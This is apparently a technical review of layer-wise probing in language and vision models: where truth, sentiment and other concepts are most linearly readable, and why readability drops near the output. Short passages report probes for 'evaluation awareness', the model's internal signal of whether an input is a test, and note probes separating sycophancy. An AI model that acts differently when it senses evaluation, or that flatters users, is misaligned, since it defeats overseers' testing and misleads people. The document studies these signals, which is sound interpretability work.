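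Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 language models. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell as 1/L^1.2, where L is the number of layers and the exponent has an uncertainty of 0.3. They explain this by proposing that many layers make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel. Averaging L independent estimates reduces the squared error in proportion to 1/L. This explanation fits the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where layers depend little on each other, better than the first half, where they build on earlier results.

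### Why the curves disagree

| Measure | Where the progress or change occurs |
|---|---|
| Prediction residual | Nearly equal steps from the first layer to the last, on well-chosen text |
| Tuned lens | Log loss tends to fall at every layer |
| Logit lens, Llama 3.1 70B | Little progress until about the middle, then rapid |
| Relative size of additions, Llama 3.1 70B | Larger in the first half, apart from a rise in the last few layers |
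| Angle of rotation, Pythia-410M | Large at both ends, even in between |
| Effect of skipping a layer on later tokens, Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly in the first half |

Results conflict most over the first half of the network, where the logit lens shows little progress in Llama 3.1 70B but PR improves steadily in other Llama models. PR and the tuned lens fit a new readout to each layer, so they can detect information in whatever coordinates the layer uses. The logit lens applies the last layer's readout, W_U, to every layer, so its curve rises both when the prediction gets better and when the representation moves into the coordinates that W_U reads. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that guesses in Llama 3 8B also change from the early layers on. A late rise in the logit lens curve is therefore poor evidence that a model starts predicting late.

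The choice of readout also affects single-number measures of how much of its depth a model uses. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) measures effective depth in three ways. The first finds the layer where additions to the residual stream switch from opposing it to reinforcing it. The other two use the logit lens to find the layer where the KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap between the top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3. Using a fitted readout instead of the logit lens could give an earlier layer on these two measures for the same model.

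The skipping experiments avoid this problem because they need no readout at intermediate layers. But they measure how much the rest of the computation depends on a layer, which can differ from how much that layer improves the prediction.

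## At what depth language models encode concepts most linearly

Linear probes often read concepts such as truth and sentiment best somewhat past the middle of a language model and less well at the last layer, whereas linear readouts of the next token tend to improve up to the last layer. The best layer for reading a concept depends on the concept, the model and the vector that the probe reads, and studies of closely related models have found it anywhere from the middle to the last few layers.

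### Truth in seven sizes of one model

Wu and Wei fitted a linear probe at every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models to tell true statements from false ones. They trained each probe on 100,000 labelled statements, using the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, a formatting token between the statement and the model's reply. The error is 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

| Parameters | Best layer | Relative depth | Reduction in error from last layer to best |
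|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

Probes at the first layer did little better than chance, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48. In all seven models, the error fell to a minimum at 64% to 80% of depth and then rose again. The depth of this minimum does not change steadily with model size, since it is deeper in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the 14-billion-parameter one.

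The best layer's advantage over the last layer shrinks in larger models, but so does the error. With a million labels, this type of probe had an error of about 0.26 in the smallest model and 0.06 in the largest. If the errors at 100,000 labels were similar, using the best layer instead of the last removed a little under a quarter of the error in both models. The smaller absolute gain is therefore weak evidence that truth is as easy to read from a large model's last layer as from its best one.

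Wu and Wei also tried a probe with a hidden layer in place of the linear one, at the same layer of the network. With a million labels, this lowered AUROC by 0.001 to 0.004 on average across 13 models. Near the peak, a linear probe therefore seems to work about as well as a small nonlinear one. The comparison does not cover the last layer, where a nonlinear probe might recover some of what the linear one misses.

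### Pairs that differ in one answer

The statements come from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts. A template turns each fact into a sentence, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". The false version replaces the answer with one that is true of someone else, here the Marine Corps. The two sentences are a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the words that determine the label.

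Because every false answer is the true answer for another subject, a probe gains little from learning that certain answers sound false. It has to detect whether the subject and the answer belong together. Wu and Wei also kept each type of fact entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. A probe trained on statements about birthplaces, for example, might be tested on statements about military service.

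This design matters for a depth curve because early layers carry a lot of information about which words occur. If those words predict the label, a probe can do well at early layers, which can flatten the curve and hide a later peak. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that saw only the words reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00.

Some pairs contain such cues. For statements about given names, a classifier that used only the sentence reached an AUROC of 0.85, because the spelling of the subject's name is a clue to the answer. Another type of fact had a weaker cue, with an AUROC of 0.61.

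A probe's error on this task also depends on which facts the model has learned. If a model never learned where Bruce Darnell served, no layer can represent the statement as true or false. Such gaps probably raise the error at every layer in small models, but they cannot explain why it rises again after the best layer.

### The best layer across many tasks

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) covers more tasks and more kinds of model than work on truth alone or Wu and Wei's layer sweep of one model family. It uses 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which measures how well a single vector per text works for tasks such as sorting texts by topic. The models include Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba.

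In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

Only some of these scores measure linear readability. Of the 32 tasks, the classification tasks fit a linear classifier to the vectors, the clustering tasks group the vectors without labels, and the reranking tasks order texts by the similarity of their vectors. A similarity score depends on every direction in the vectors, including those unrelated to the label, which a trained classifier can ignore. Part of the gain in the middle layers could therefore come from distances that better reflect how similar the texts are, with little change in a linear probe's accuracy.

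In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used only classification tasks. They ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations, including over 54,000 on nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The tasks were 24 text classification problems in 31 languages, and each probe took the average of the token vectors as input.

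Odonnat and colleagues also probed eight points within each layer. A transformer layer runs attention and then a feed-forward network, with a normalisation step before each. The output of the second normalisation step, which is the input to the feed-forward network, gave the best result in eight of the nine models. Its best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, with an average of 60%.

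The average of 60% therefore describes the normalised vectors and not the residual stream, which most other studies probe. The difference is large:

| Model | Last layer, residual stream (%) | Residual stream at 60% depth | Normalised vector at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 |
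| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 |

The last two columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points. Moving to 60% depth in the residual stream raises accuracy by about half a point on average but lowers it for the smallest Llama model. Using the normalised vector raises accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Odonnat and colleagues chose the depth and the point inside the layer after seeing the test results, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

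Normalisation may help for reasons unrelated to where a model represents a concept. A few tokens with very long vectors can dominate an average, and normalising each vector first prevents that. Normalising also evens out the scale of the activations, which changes the effect of penalising the probe's weights. Odonnat and colleagues did not separate these effects from those of depth.

Even with the better readout, an intermediate layer does not always outperform the last layer. The normalised vector at 60% depth beat the last layer's residual stream in 78% of the 216 combinations of model and task.

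### Images, and inputs unlike the training data

The last layer does better in vision models than in language models. Skean and colleagues probed five vision transformers for ImageNet classes, and in four of them accuracy rose through to the last layers. The exception was AIM, whose accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer. AIM learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token.

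Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 vision models on 18 datasets. Probes most often worked best in the last layer, though usually on the activations inside its feed-forward network rather than on its output. Intermediate layers had a clearer advantage on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as the quick drawings in the Quickdraw dataset.

Changing the test images had a similar effect. The researchers trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the best layer moved earlier and its advantage over the last layer's output grew. This suggests that a layer chosen on clean data may be too deep for a probe used on unfamiliar inputs. Odonnat and colleagues did not run the same test on language models.

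In one experiment, a pretrained vision model's training data differed greatly from the new task, and probe accuracy rose and then fell across the layers. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the new task, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers, as it does in ordinary classifiers. The same architecture can therefore produce either curve, depending on whether it was trained to predict the label being probed.

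### A dip where others find the peak

*Layer by Layer* and Odonnat and colleagues place the best layers of several language models near the middle. But Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found some of the weakest results in the middle layers. They tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two text embedding models.

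On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, performance improved over the early layers, fell or stalled at about 40% to 60% of depth, and then recovered. The highest scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Reranking scores stayed almost constant with depth, and clustering scores generally improved but fluctuated from layer to layer.

To find the cause of the dip, Rizwan and colleagues measured how much the vectors reflect wording rather than meaning. Each test item had three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused most of the original's words but meant something else. A layer passed an item if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor's. The pass rate often dipped in the middle layers with averaged token vectors, but tended to stall or rise slowly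 there with last-token vectors.

A linear probe for the identity of each token also did worst around mid-depth, where layers failed this test. Both wording and meaning were harder to read there, so the dip does not simply mark a stage where the model still encodes wording and has yet to replace it with meaning.

Rizwan and colleagues' result conflicts with that of Skean and colleagues in *Layer by Layer*, and the choice of tasks explains only part of the conflict. Rizwan and colleagues found no dip for clustering and reranking, which are two of the three task types in *Layer by Layer*, but they found no mid-depth peak for those tasks either.

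The conflict with Odonnat and colleagues is sharper, because both groups tested Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on classification. Odonnat and colleagues found the best depth near 50%, where the other group found a dip. The choice of readout may explain some of this difference. Odonnat and colleagues found their peak in normalised vectors inside the layer, and their gains in the residual stream were much smaller. The tasks and languages also differed. Nobody has yet compared both readouts on the same tasks at every layer, which would be the obvious test.

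All three groups agree that the last layer often does not encode concepts most linearly. The evidence that linearity peaks at any particular earlier depth is weaker.

### Curves with several peaks

The phrase "best layer" suggests a curve with one summit. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, examined 35 language models for seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Henry, an independent researcher, compared the last-token vectors of two contrasting sets of texts at each layer, using 250 pairs per concept. The separation between sets A and B is

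S = ‖x̄_A − x̄_B‖ / √((Var_A + Var_B)/2)

with the same x̄ and Var as in the class-distance normalised variance V of Galanti, György and Hutter. S equals 1/√V, so it rises exactly when V falls.

Henry found an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model, each around a local maximum of S. In Pythia-1.4B, sentiment had one region, which peaked at 42% of depth, while temporal order had peaks at 17% and 50%.

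The number of peaks depends on how large a rise must be to count as one. Henry counted peaks that rose above their surroundings by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and merged neighbouring peaks if the valley between them was shallower than 3%. With thresholds this low, some of the smaller peaks may be noise.

The layer where S peaks also may not be the layer where the concept is most linearly separable, as Henry acknowledges. The variance in the formula includes directions that do not affect a linear boundary. The bound that links V to accuracy guarantees 75% accuracy only when S reaches 4. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the highest S for credibility was 1.17, which is too low for the bound to give any guarantee. A trained probe might still do well at that layer, or do better at another.

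Henry's corrections show how unstable the location of a maximum can be. The first version of the paper placed the credibility peak of GPT-2 XL at 60% of depth, but the peak moved to 94% after Henry rebuilt the dataset. The curve has two high regions, and the deeper one is higher with the new data. The average number of regions also fell from 3.4 to 2.2, and Henry withdrew several other claims.

These results are weaker evidence than a sweep of trained probes with a large test set, but they illustrate a problem with reporting only one depth. If two peaks in the curve are nearly equal, a small change in the data can move the "best layer" by a third of the network's depth while hardly changing the curve.

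### Does the kind of concept decide the depth?

Research on older models suggested that layers encode concepts in a regular order. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues found that the layers of BERT follow the steps of a traditional language-processing system. Henry summarises this work as showing that shallow layers encode surface features and syntax, while deeper layers encode meaning. If so, a probe for parts of speech should be most accurate at an earlier layer than a probe for truth.

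Parts of speech fit this order only loosely. Probes identified them slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but when a word was hidden from BERT, probes identified its part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Knowing a hidden word's part of speech helps to predict the word, so it is closely related to the training target. The depth at which a model encodes a concept most linearly can thus depend on how useful the concept is for the prediction at the position being probed.

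Rizwan and colleagues' results with token-identity probes are also evidence against a smooth progression from wording to meaning. Probe accuracy fell towards mid-depth, partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end.

Henry tested whether concepts peak in a consistent order across models. The first version of the paper reported a moderate median rank correlation of 0.47. In the corrected analysis, the median was 0.05, and the correlation was positive in only 17 of 29 models. A companion analysis of 17 concepts found partial support for a consistent order. For now, the depth at which a concept peaks in one model is a poor predictor of whether it peaks earlier or later than other concepts in another model.

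The best-known result on places and dates concerns model size. Wu and Wei cite probes by Gurnee and Tegmark that recover both more accurately from larger Llama 2 models, but this does not establish which layers make the information easiest to recover. Henry's temporal-order concept is the order of events in a text, so its two peaks in Pythia-1.4B do not indicate where dates would peak.

| Concept or task | Model | What the readout uses | Peak depth | Source |
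|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | Qwen2.5, seven sizes | Last token, residual stream, linear probe | 64–80% | Wu and Wei |
| 24 classification tasks | Qwen3 | Average token, normalised, linear probe | About 70% | Odonnat and colleagues |
| 24 classification tasks | Llama 3, Gemma 3 | Average token, normalised, linear probe | Near 50% | Odonnat and colleagues |
| 32 embedding tasks | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and others | Layer output, with linear classifiers, clustering or similarity | Often near the middle | Skean and colleagues |
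| Classification, retrieval, sentence similarity | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two embedding models | Sentence vector, with linear classifiers or similarity | Usually the last few layers, after a dip at 40–60% | Rizwan and colleagues |
| Sentiment | Pythia-1.4B | Last token, distance between class means | 42% | Henry |
| Temporal order | Pythia-1.4B | Last token, distance between class means | 50%, with a lesser region at 17% | Henry |
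| Negation | GPT-2 XL | Last token, distance between class means | 40%, nearly tied with 27% | Henry |
| Causation | GPT-2 XL | Last token, distance between class means | About 52% | Henry |
| Credibility | GPT-2 XL | Last token, distance between class means | 94% | Henry |

Differences of a few percentage points between rows mean little, since some studies count layers from 0 and others from 1. The most informative comparisons keep the model and the readout fixed. In GPT-2 XL, the peaks for negation and credibility are 54 percentage points apart, too far for layer numbering to explain. By contrast, the peak for truth stays within a 16-point range across Qwen2.5 models that differ in size by a factor of more than 100.

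Scores do not always fall after the best layer. The reranking scores were flat, and the sycophancy groups in *Gotta Catch them all* stayed linearly separable well past the layer where they were most compact. Scores often decline towards the output, but whether they do also depends on whether the measure still has room to change.

### Choosing a layer

Anyone probing a new model should try several depths and choose between them on validation data, but they need not fit a probe to every layer. In their main experiments, Wu and Wei tried five depths for most models (40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%) and chose one separately for each run. Given the results of Rizwan and colleagues, it makes sense to add a depth around 90%.

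If only one depth can be tested, 60% to 70% of the way through a language model is a reasonable default. For classification, using a fixed depth can sacrifice little performance. In the models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the normalised vector at 60% depth recovered 86% of the gain available from the best layer and the best point within it. Taking the normalised vector from its best layer raised this to 99.8%, while taking the residual stream from its best layer recovered only 39%, so the point within the layer mattered more than the exact depth.

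A probe that reads all layers removes the need to choose one, but it needs more labels. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Wu and Wei's all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and their single-layer probe has 3,584. With 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model, the single-layer probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe first had the higher AUROC at 10,000 labels in the three largest models and at about 32,000 in the four smaller ones.

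With a million labels, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 in the smallest model but by less than 0.005 in the two largest. Even this gain may not come from combining layers, because the all-layer probe also uses more tokens. In a separate test, Wu and Wei used a single layer and learned a weight for each of the last 64 token positions. Compared with using the last token alone, this lowered the error by 0.025 to 0.046 across three model sizes with 10,000 labels, but did worse with only 100. In two of those models, the all-layer probe had not yet overtaken the last-token probe at 10,000 labels. With several thousand labels, adding token positions at one good layer is therefore worth trying before adding more layers.

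The best layer for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing the model's behaviour. Henry predicted that intervening in the middle of a region of high separation would work best, but the results did not support this. In a small behavioural test, suppressing a concept at its separation peak did no better than chance compared with a matched control.

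## Why concepts become harder to read linearly near the output

Two research groups have proved that next-token training favours linear representations of concepts in a language model's last layer, yet probes usually read concepts best some way before it. Lee and colleagues list this apparent mismatch among the field's open problems. Some of the proposed explanations compete, while others describe the same process with different measurements.

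### What the proofs cover

Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues published the proofs in 2024. Both groups model the probability of the next token y after a text x as

P(y|x) = softmax(h·u_y)

where h is the last representation and u_y is token y's vector in the output layer. The difference between two log probabilities is then linear in h:

log P(queen|x) − log P(king|x) = h·(u_queen − u_king)

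A single direction therefore measures how much more likely the model is to output "queen" than "king". If the difference vectors for other such pairs point the same way, one direction can be used to read gender for all of them. Park and colleagues prove that, if angles are measured in a suitable way, the direction used to read a concept from h is also the one that changes the concept when added to h. Jiang and colleagues attribute this linear structure to the softmax function and the cross-entropy loss.

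Lee and colleagues point out that the formula holds only immediately before the output layer, so the proofs do not extend to earlier layers. The proofs also cover only concepts that the next token expresses. For example, after "He is the", the choice between "king" and "queen" expresses gender. But after a complete statement, the next token may be the same whether the statement is true or false, in which case the proofs give no reason to expect truth to be linear in the last layer. The proofs are therefore consistent with the probe results, but they don't explain why a concept becomes harder to read in later layers.

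### The last vector has only one use

Concepts may become harder to read linearly near the output because later layers can overwrite information that is irrelevant to the next token without raising the loss. In a model that processes text from left to right, later positions can use a token's middle-layer vector through attention, so that vector can contribute to many predictions. No attention step follows the last layer, so its output at each position affects only the prediction of the next token.

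If this is right, concepts should become harder to read linearly in late layers when the next token does not depend on them. He and Su's regressions fit this prediction, since the layers that made the next token easier to predict also made the current and previous tokens harder to recover.

*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tests models that handle both text and images on questions such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" A model has to identify the elephant, but its answer need not mention one. The study's method turns a token's internal vector into a picture. In the model Show-o2, pictures made from the position just before the answer showed the intermediate concept in 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and in none at layer 27. The method still worked at both layers, recovering the concept in all 15 cases when its own word appeared in a plain sentence. The evidence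 is narrow, since only one of the other four models showed the concept at that position at all, in at most 4 of 13 questions.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that word identity is easy to read in early layers and becomes less accessible later, while inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, stays readable throughout. This may be because inflection often constrains the next word, as when a plural subject requires a plural verb.

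Late layers do not make every concept harder to read. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) probed for whether a text comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. In the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the probe did best at 96% and 97% of depth, far later than the probes for truth in the same two models. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, it did best at 2% and 3%, where a probe can use little more than the words themselves. The explanation fits these results only if the next token depends on this distinction in the two smaller models and much less in the larger ones, and there is no independent evidence for that.

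### Does the training task decide?

If late layers specialise in the training target, changing the target should change how linear separability varies across layers. Voita, Sennrich and Titov tested this in 2019 by training the same transformer design on different tasks. In models trained to predict the next word, the representations gradually lost information about the current word from layer to layer. In models trained to fill in hidden words, they first lost some information about a word's identity, then recovered it near the output, where the task required it. In 2020, linear probes of OpenAI's image GPT, a transformer trained to predict the pixels of an image in sequence, worked best in the middle layers.

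Skean and colleagues make a broader comparison:

| Model | Training task | Best layers for probes and embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Mamba | Predict the next token | Before the last |
| BERT | Fill in hidden tokens | Before the last |
| AIM | Predict the next image patch | Intermediate |
| BEiT, MAE | Reconstruct hidden image patches | Last |
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for altered copies of an image | Last |
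| ViT | Predict the class label | Last |

All five image models are transformers evaluated with the same ImageNet probe, which suggests that the training task explains why AIM differs from the rest. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting a sequence step by step causes the mid-depth peak, whatever the type of data. BERT does not fit that conclusion, because it predicts missing words from the words on both sides, but its intermediate layers still outperform its last one.

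A mismatch between the training target and the probed label fits more of the table. ViT is trained on the same labels that the probe predicts. BERT is trained to predict specific words, a task far from identifying the topic of a text. MAE can still fit this explanation, even though it is trained to reconstruct pixels, because its encoder feeds a separate decoder that users discard after training. The encoder's last layer is therefore not the last layer of the trained network. Skean and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Bordes and colleagues in which removing the final layers of self-supervised image networks improved accuracy on other tasks. BEiT has no such decoder and remains hard to explain this way.

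Contrastive training, which teaches a network to match related items, can also leave a concept hard to read. CLIP, for example, learns to match captions with images. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed the last layer of CLIP's text encoder and obtained a score of 0.292 for colours but only 0.066 for spatial relations. Matching a caption to the right image probably depends more often on colour than on whether a cup is left or right of a plate.

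The tunnel in very deep classifiers similarly makes some concepts harder to read linearly, because its layers discard differences that the training labels do not require. But a probe for the training label itself does not get worse in these layers. Whether probe accuracy rises or falls across layers seems to depend more on how the probe's target relates to the training label than on depth itself.

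### Compression in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues offer another explanation, based on compression. Take the token vectors of one prompt as the rows of a matrix Z. The eigenvalues of ZZᵀ measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, and so on, and the prompt entropy is

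S = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Four perpendicular vectors of equal length have shares of ¼ each and an entropy of 2 bits. Four vectors along the same line have an entropy of 0.

In Pythia, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. The dip deepens during training and is deeper in larger models. Skean and colleagues infer that the middle layers filter out local detail and keep what matters for the text's meaning, which makes concepts easier to extract. The later layers expand the representation again.

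Skean and colleagues' own comparisons weaken the link between compression and readability. BERT's prompt entropy stays high throughout, and Mamba's changes little, but in both models intermediate layers still outperform the last. Two versions of Llama 3 adapted to produce text embeddings both became more stable under small changes to the text, although prompt entropy rose in one and fell in the other. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training had higher entropy than the original, which they interpret as an advantage because it preserves context. If both high and low entropy can be good, the measure cannot predict the best layer without a rule for the right balance.

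Rizwan and colleagues dispute that the most compressed layers perform best. In their models, prompt entropy reached its minimum and began to recover at 40% to 60% of depth, where classification and retrieval scores also dipped. Scores peaked later, after entropy had begun to rise. One of their embedding models, which uses bidirectional attention, had roughly constant entropy across its layers. Its scores still showed a similar mid-depth weakness, so this weakness can occur without a drop in entropy.

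Other measurements on overlapping tasks favour the middle layers, so this objection does not settle where the peak lies. It does show that low entropy can occur without good embeddings, and that the dip Rizwan and colleagues found can occur without low entropy.

### One very long vector

Prompt entropy can also fall for a reason unrelated to meaning. In the example with four perpendicular vectors, making just one vector ten times longer raises its share to 97% and lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 0.24, although the other three vectors carry the same information as before.

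Something similar happens in language models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced the entropy dip to the token that marks the beginning of a text. In six models, that token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. Researchers call such unusually large values massive activations.

The proof that one long vector lowers entropy is short. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest eigenvalue of ZZᵀ equals the largest total squared length that the token vectors can have along any single direction. Along the first token's own direction, this total is

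M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at least this large, and its share of the total is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). With 1,000 ordinary vectors of length 1 and a first vector of length 1,000, the share is at least 99.9%. Prompt entropy then cannot exceed about 0.02 bits, while the maximum for so many tokens is about 10.

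To test whether the long vector causes the compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the beginning-of-text token in Llama 3 8B. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the long vector grows in several stages, they had to block every stage to remove the compression.

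This also explains why Skean and colleagues found that the residual stream loses much more entropy than the separate outputs of attention and the feed-forward networks. The residual stream carries the long vector forward from the layer that created it, while the outputs of later components need not contain it. The difference does not require the residual connections to filter information.

The same intervention eliminated attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of an attention head's weight but contribute almost nothing to its output. A head that attends to such a token therefore barely changes the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that attention sinks limit how much information mixes between tokens in the middle layers and preserve the information gathered in the early layers.

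Two later studies qualify the idea of a single mechanism. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) confirms that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and finds that they then keep a stable direction, which makes the representations less diverse. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing a model's normalisation can suppress massive activations without removing attention sinks.

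The link between long vectors and readable concepts has not yet been established. The experiment on Llama 3 8B measured entropy, attention sinks and vector length, but not whether concepts became harder to probe in the middle layers. A probe that reads only the last token does not take the long vector as input, so the vector could help it only indirectly, through attention. For a probe that averages all tokens, the long vector is mostly a hindrance.

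Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that probes do best at 25% to 75% of the network's depth, which is inside the compressed phase they identify. That phase runs from 20% to 85% of depth, so almost any peak away from the two ends of the network would fall within it.

### More dimensions, or fewer?

Other studies seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the middle layers use unusually many dimensions. They measure intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within a set of points. Points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the wire occupies three-dimensional space. Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, because doubling the radius around a point on a d-dimensional surface multiplies the number of neighbours within that radius by about 2ᵈ.

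Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, computed intrinsic dimension from the last-token vectors of 10,000 short texts at every layer of six Pythia and OPT models. It tended to peak in the middle layers. Linear probes for properties of meaning did best near that peak, but the performance of probes for surface properties was not related to it. These findings agree with earlier work in which Cheng and others interpreted the peak as a phase where a model builds abstract features of the text.

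The main experiment used linear regressions on a model's response to the words of podcasts to predict brain activity in people listening to them. The layers that predicted it best were 40% to 70% of the way through the model, whereas the last layer was always the best at predicting the next token. Across the layers of all six models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and the accuracy of the brain predictions was 0.88 for brain scans and 0.83 for electrodes placed on the brain's surface. Next-token error correlated less strongly with that accuracy, at −0.63 and −0.31. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and also found support for an advantage of intermediate layers.

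High dimension alone could help a linear readout, since Cover's count shows that more dimensions allow more separations. Cheng and colleagues tested this by raising the intrinsic dimension of random features of the words. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity rose slightly, then levelled off at about 0.04. Layers of trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high dimension is a symptom of rich features and does not itself cause accurate prediction. However, brain activity is a much broader target than a single concept such as truth or sentiment, so the result applies to such concepts only by analogy.

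A layer can have both low prompt entropy and high intrinsic dimension because the two measures describe different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy is computed from the tokens within one text, so one long vector, such as that of the beginning-of-text token, can dominate it. Intrinsic dimension is computed from the last tokens of many texts, which excludes that token. The interpretations still conflict. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that concepts are easy to read because the middle layers confine them to a few directions, while Cheng and colleagues associate readable concepts with many directions. The evidence favours Cheng and colleagues because they measured the kind of vector that a last-token probe reads.

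### Stages of computation

Lad and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language models work in stages. They deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones and observed how the effects varied with depth. In their account, early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, the next layers build features of the text, later layers turn those features into a prediction, and the final layers sharpen it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the network into three phases, with boundaries where massive activations appear and fade. Cheng and colleagues describe two phases, abstraction followed by prediction.

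All three versions imply that concepts should be easiest to read linearly while the prediction is still improving. On ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear probes did best at 25% to 75% of the network's depth. The accuracy of answers read with the logit lens hardly improved until about the middle, then rose sharply. The logit lens may make this rise look later than it is, but Cheng and colleagues fitted a readout to each layer and found a similar order, with predictions of brain activity peaking first.

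Dividing the network into stages organises the observations but does not explain why concepts become harder to read linearly at the end of the feature-building phase. A model could in principle compute its prediction in some directions and leave the concepts untouched in others. The explanation must come from elsewhere, such as the limited use of the last vector. A fixed sequence of stages also does not easily explain why the best layer for probing evaluation awareness moved from the end of the network to its beginning as the models grew.

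### Erased, diluted or encoded differently?

Lower probe accuracy can have several causes. Complete erasure of the concept is the least likely in ordinary language models, because the whole prompt can in principle be recovered from their representations.

Shrinking a concept's direction raises a probe's error only if the probe has too few labels or too strong a penalty on large weights to compensate. In Wu and Wei's tests, the error rose after the best layer even with 100,000 labels, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to be the whole cause. The penalty they used could still have contributed.

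Later layers can also dilute a concept by adding other content along the same direction. Suppose true and false statements average +1 and −1 along a direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. A boundary at 0 classifies 97.7% correctly. If later layers add unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy along that direction falls to 81%. A linear probe can recover the lost accuracy only if it can read the added content from other directions and subtract it. Dilution is plausible because the vectors of ordinary tokens grow in the second half of the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that this growth began 40% to 60% of the way through the layers.

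If concepts become harder to read near the output mainly because predictions crowd them, wider models should be less affected, since they should have more room to keep the two apart. Using the best layer instead of the last should then remove a smaller share of the error in wider models. In Wu and Wei's data, that share was about the same in the smallest model (width 896) and the largest (width 8,192).

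A concept may instead survive in a nonlinear form. Comparing a linear probe with a small neural network at the same late layer can test this. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* found that in the last layer of CLIP's text encoder, replacing the linear probe with a network with two hidden layers raised the score for spatial relations only from 0.066 to 0.086. In an early layer, the network reached 0.214. The paper concludes that the final token has lost the relation rather than encoding it nonlinearly.

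That conclusion depends on how good the nonlinear probe is. On a baseline that represents a caption only by its words, the same nonlinear probe scored 0.218 and a linear probe scored 0.359. A nonlinear probe that cannot match a linear one on simple input may also miss structure in the last layer. Nonlinear probes can also overstate what a layer encodes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, they identified words more accurately than linear probes but were less selective, so memorisation probably accounts for part of the gain.

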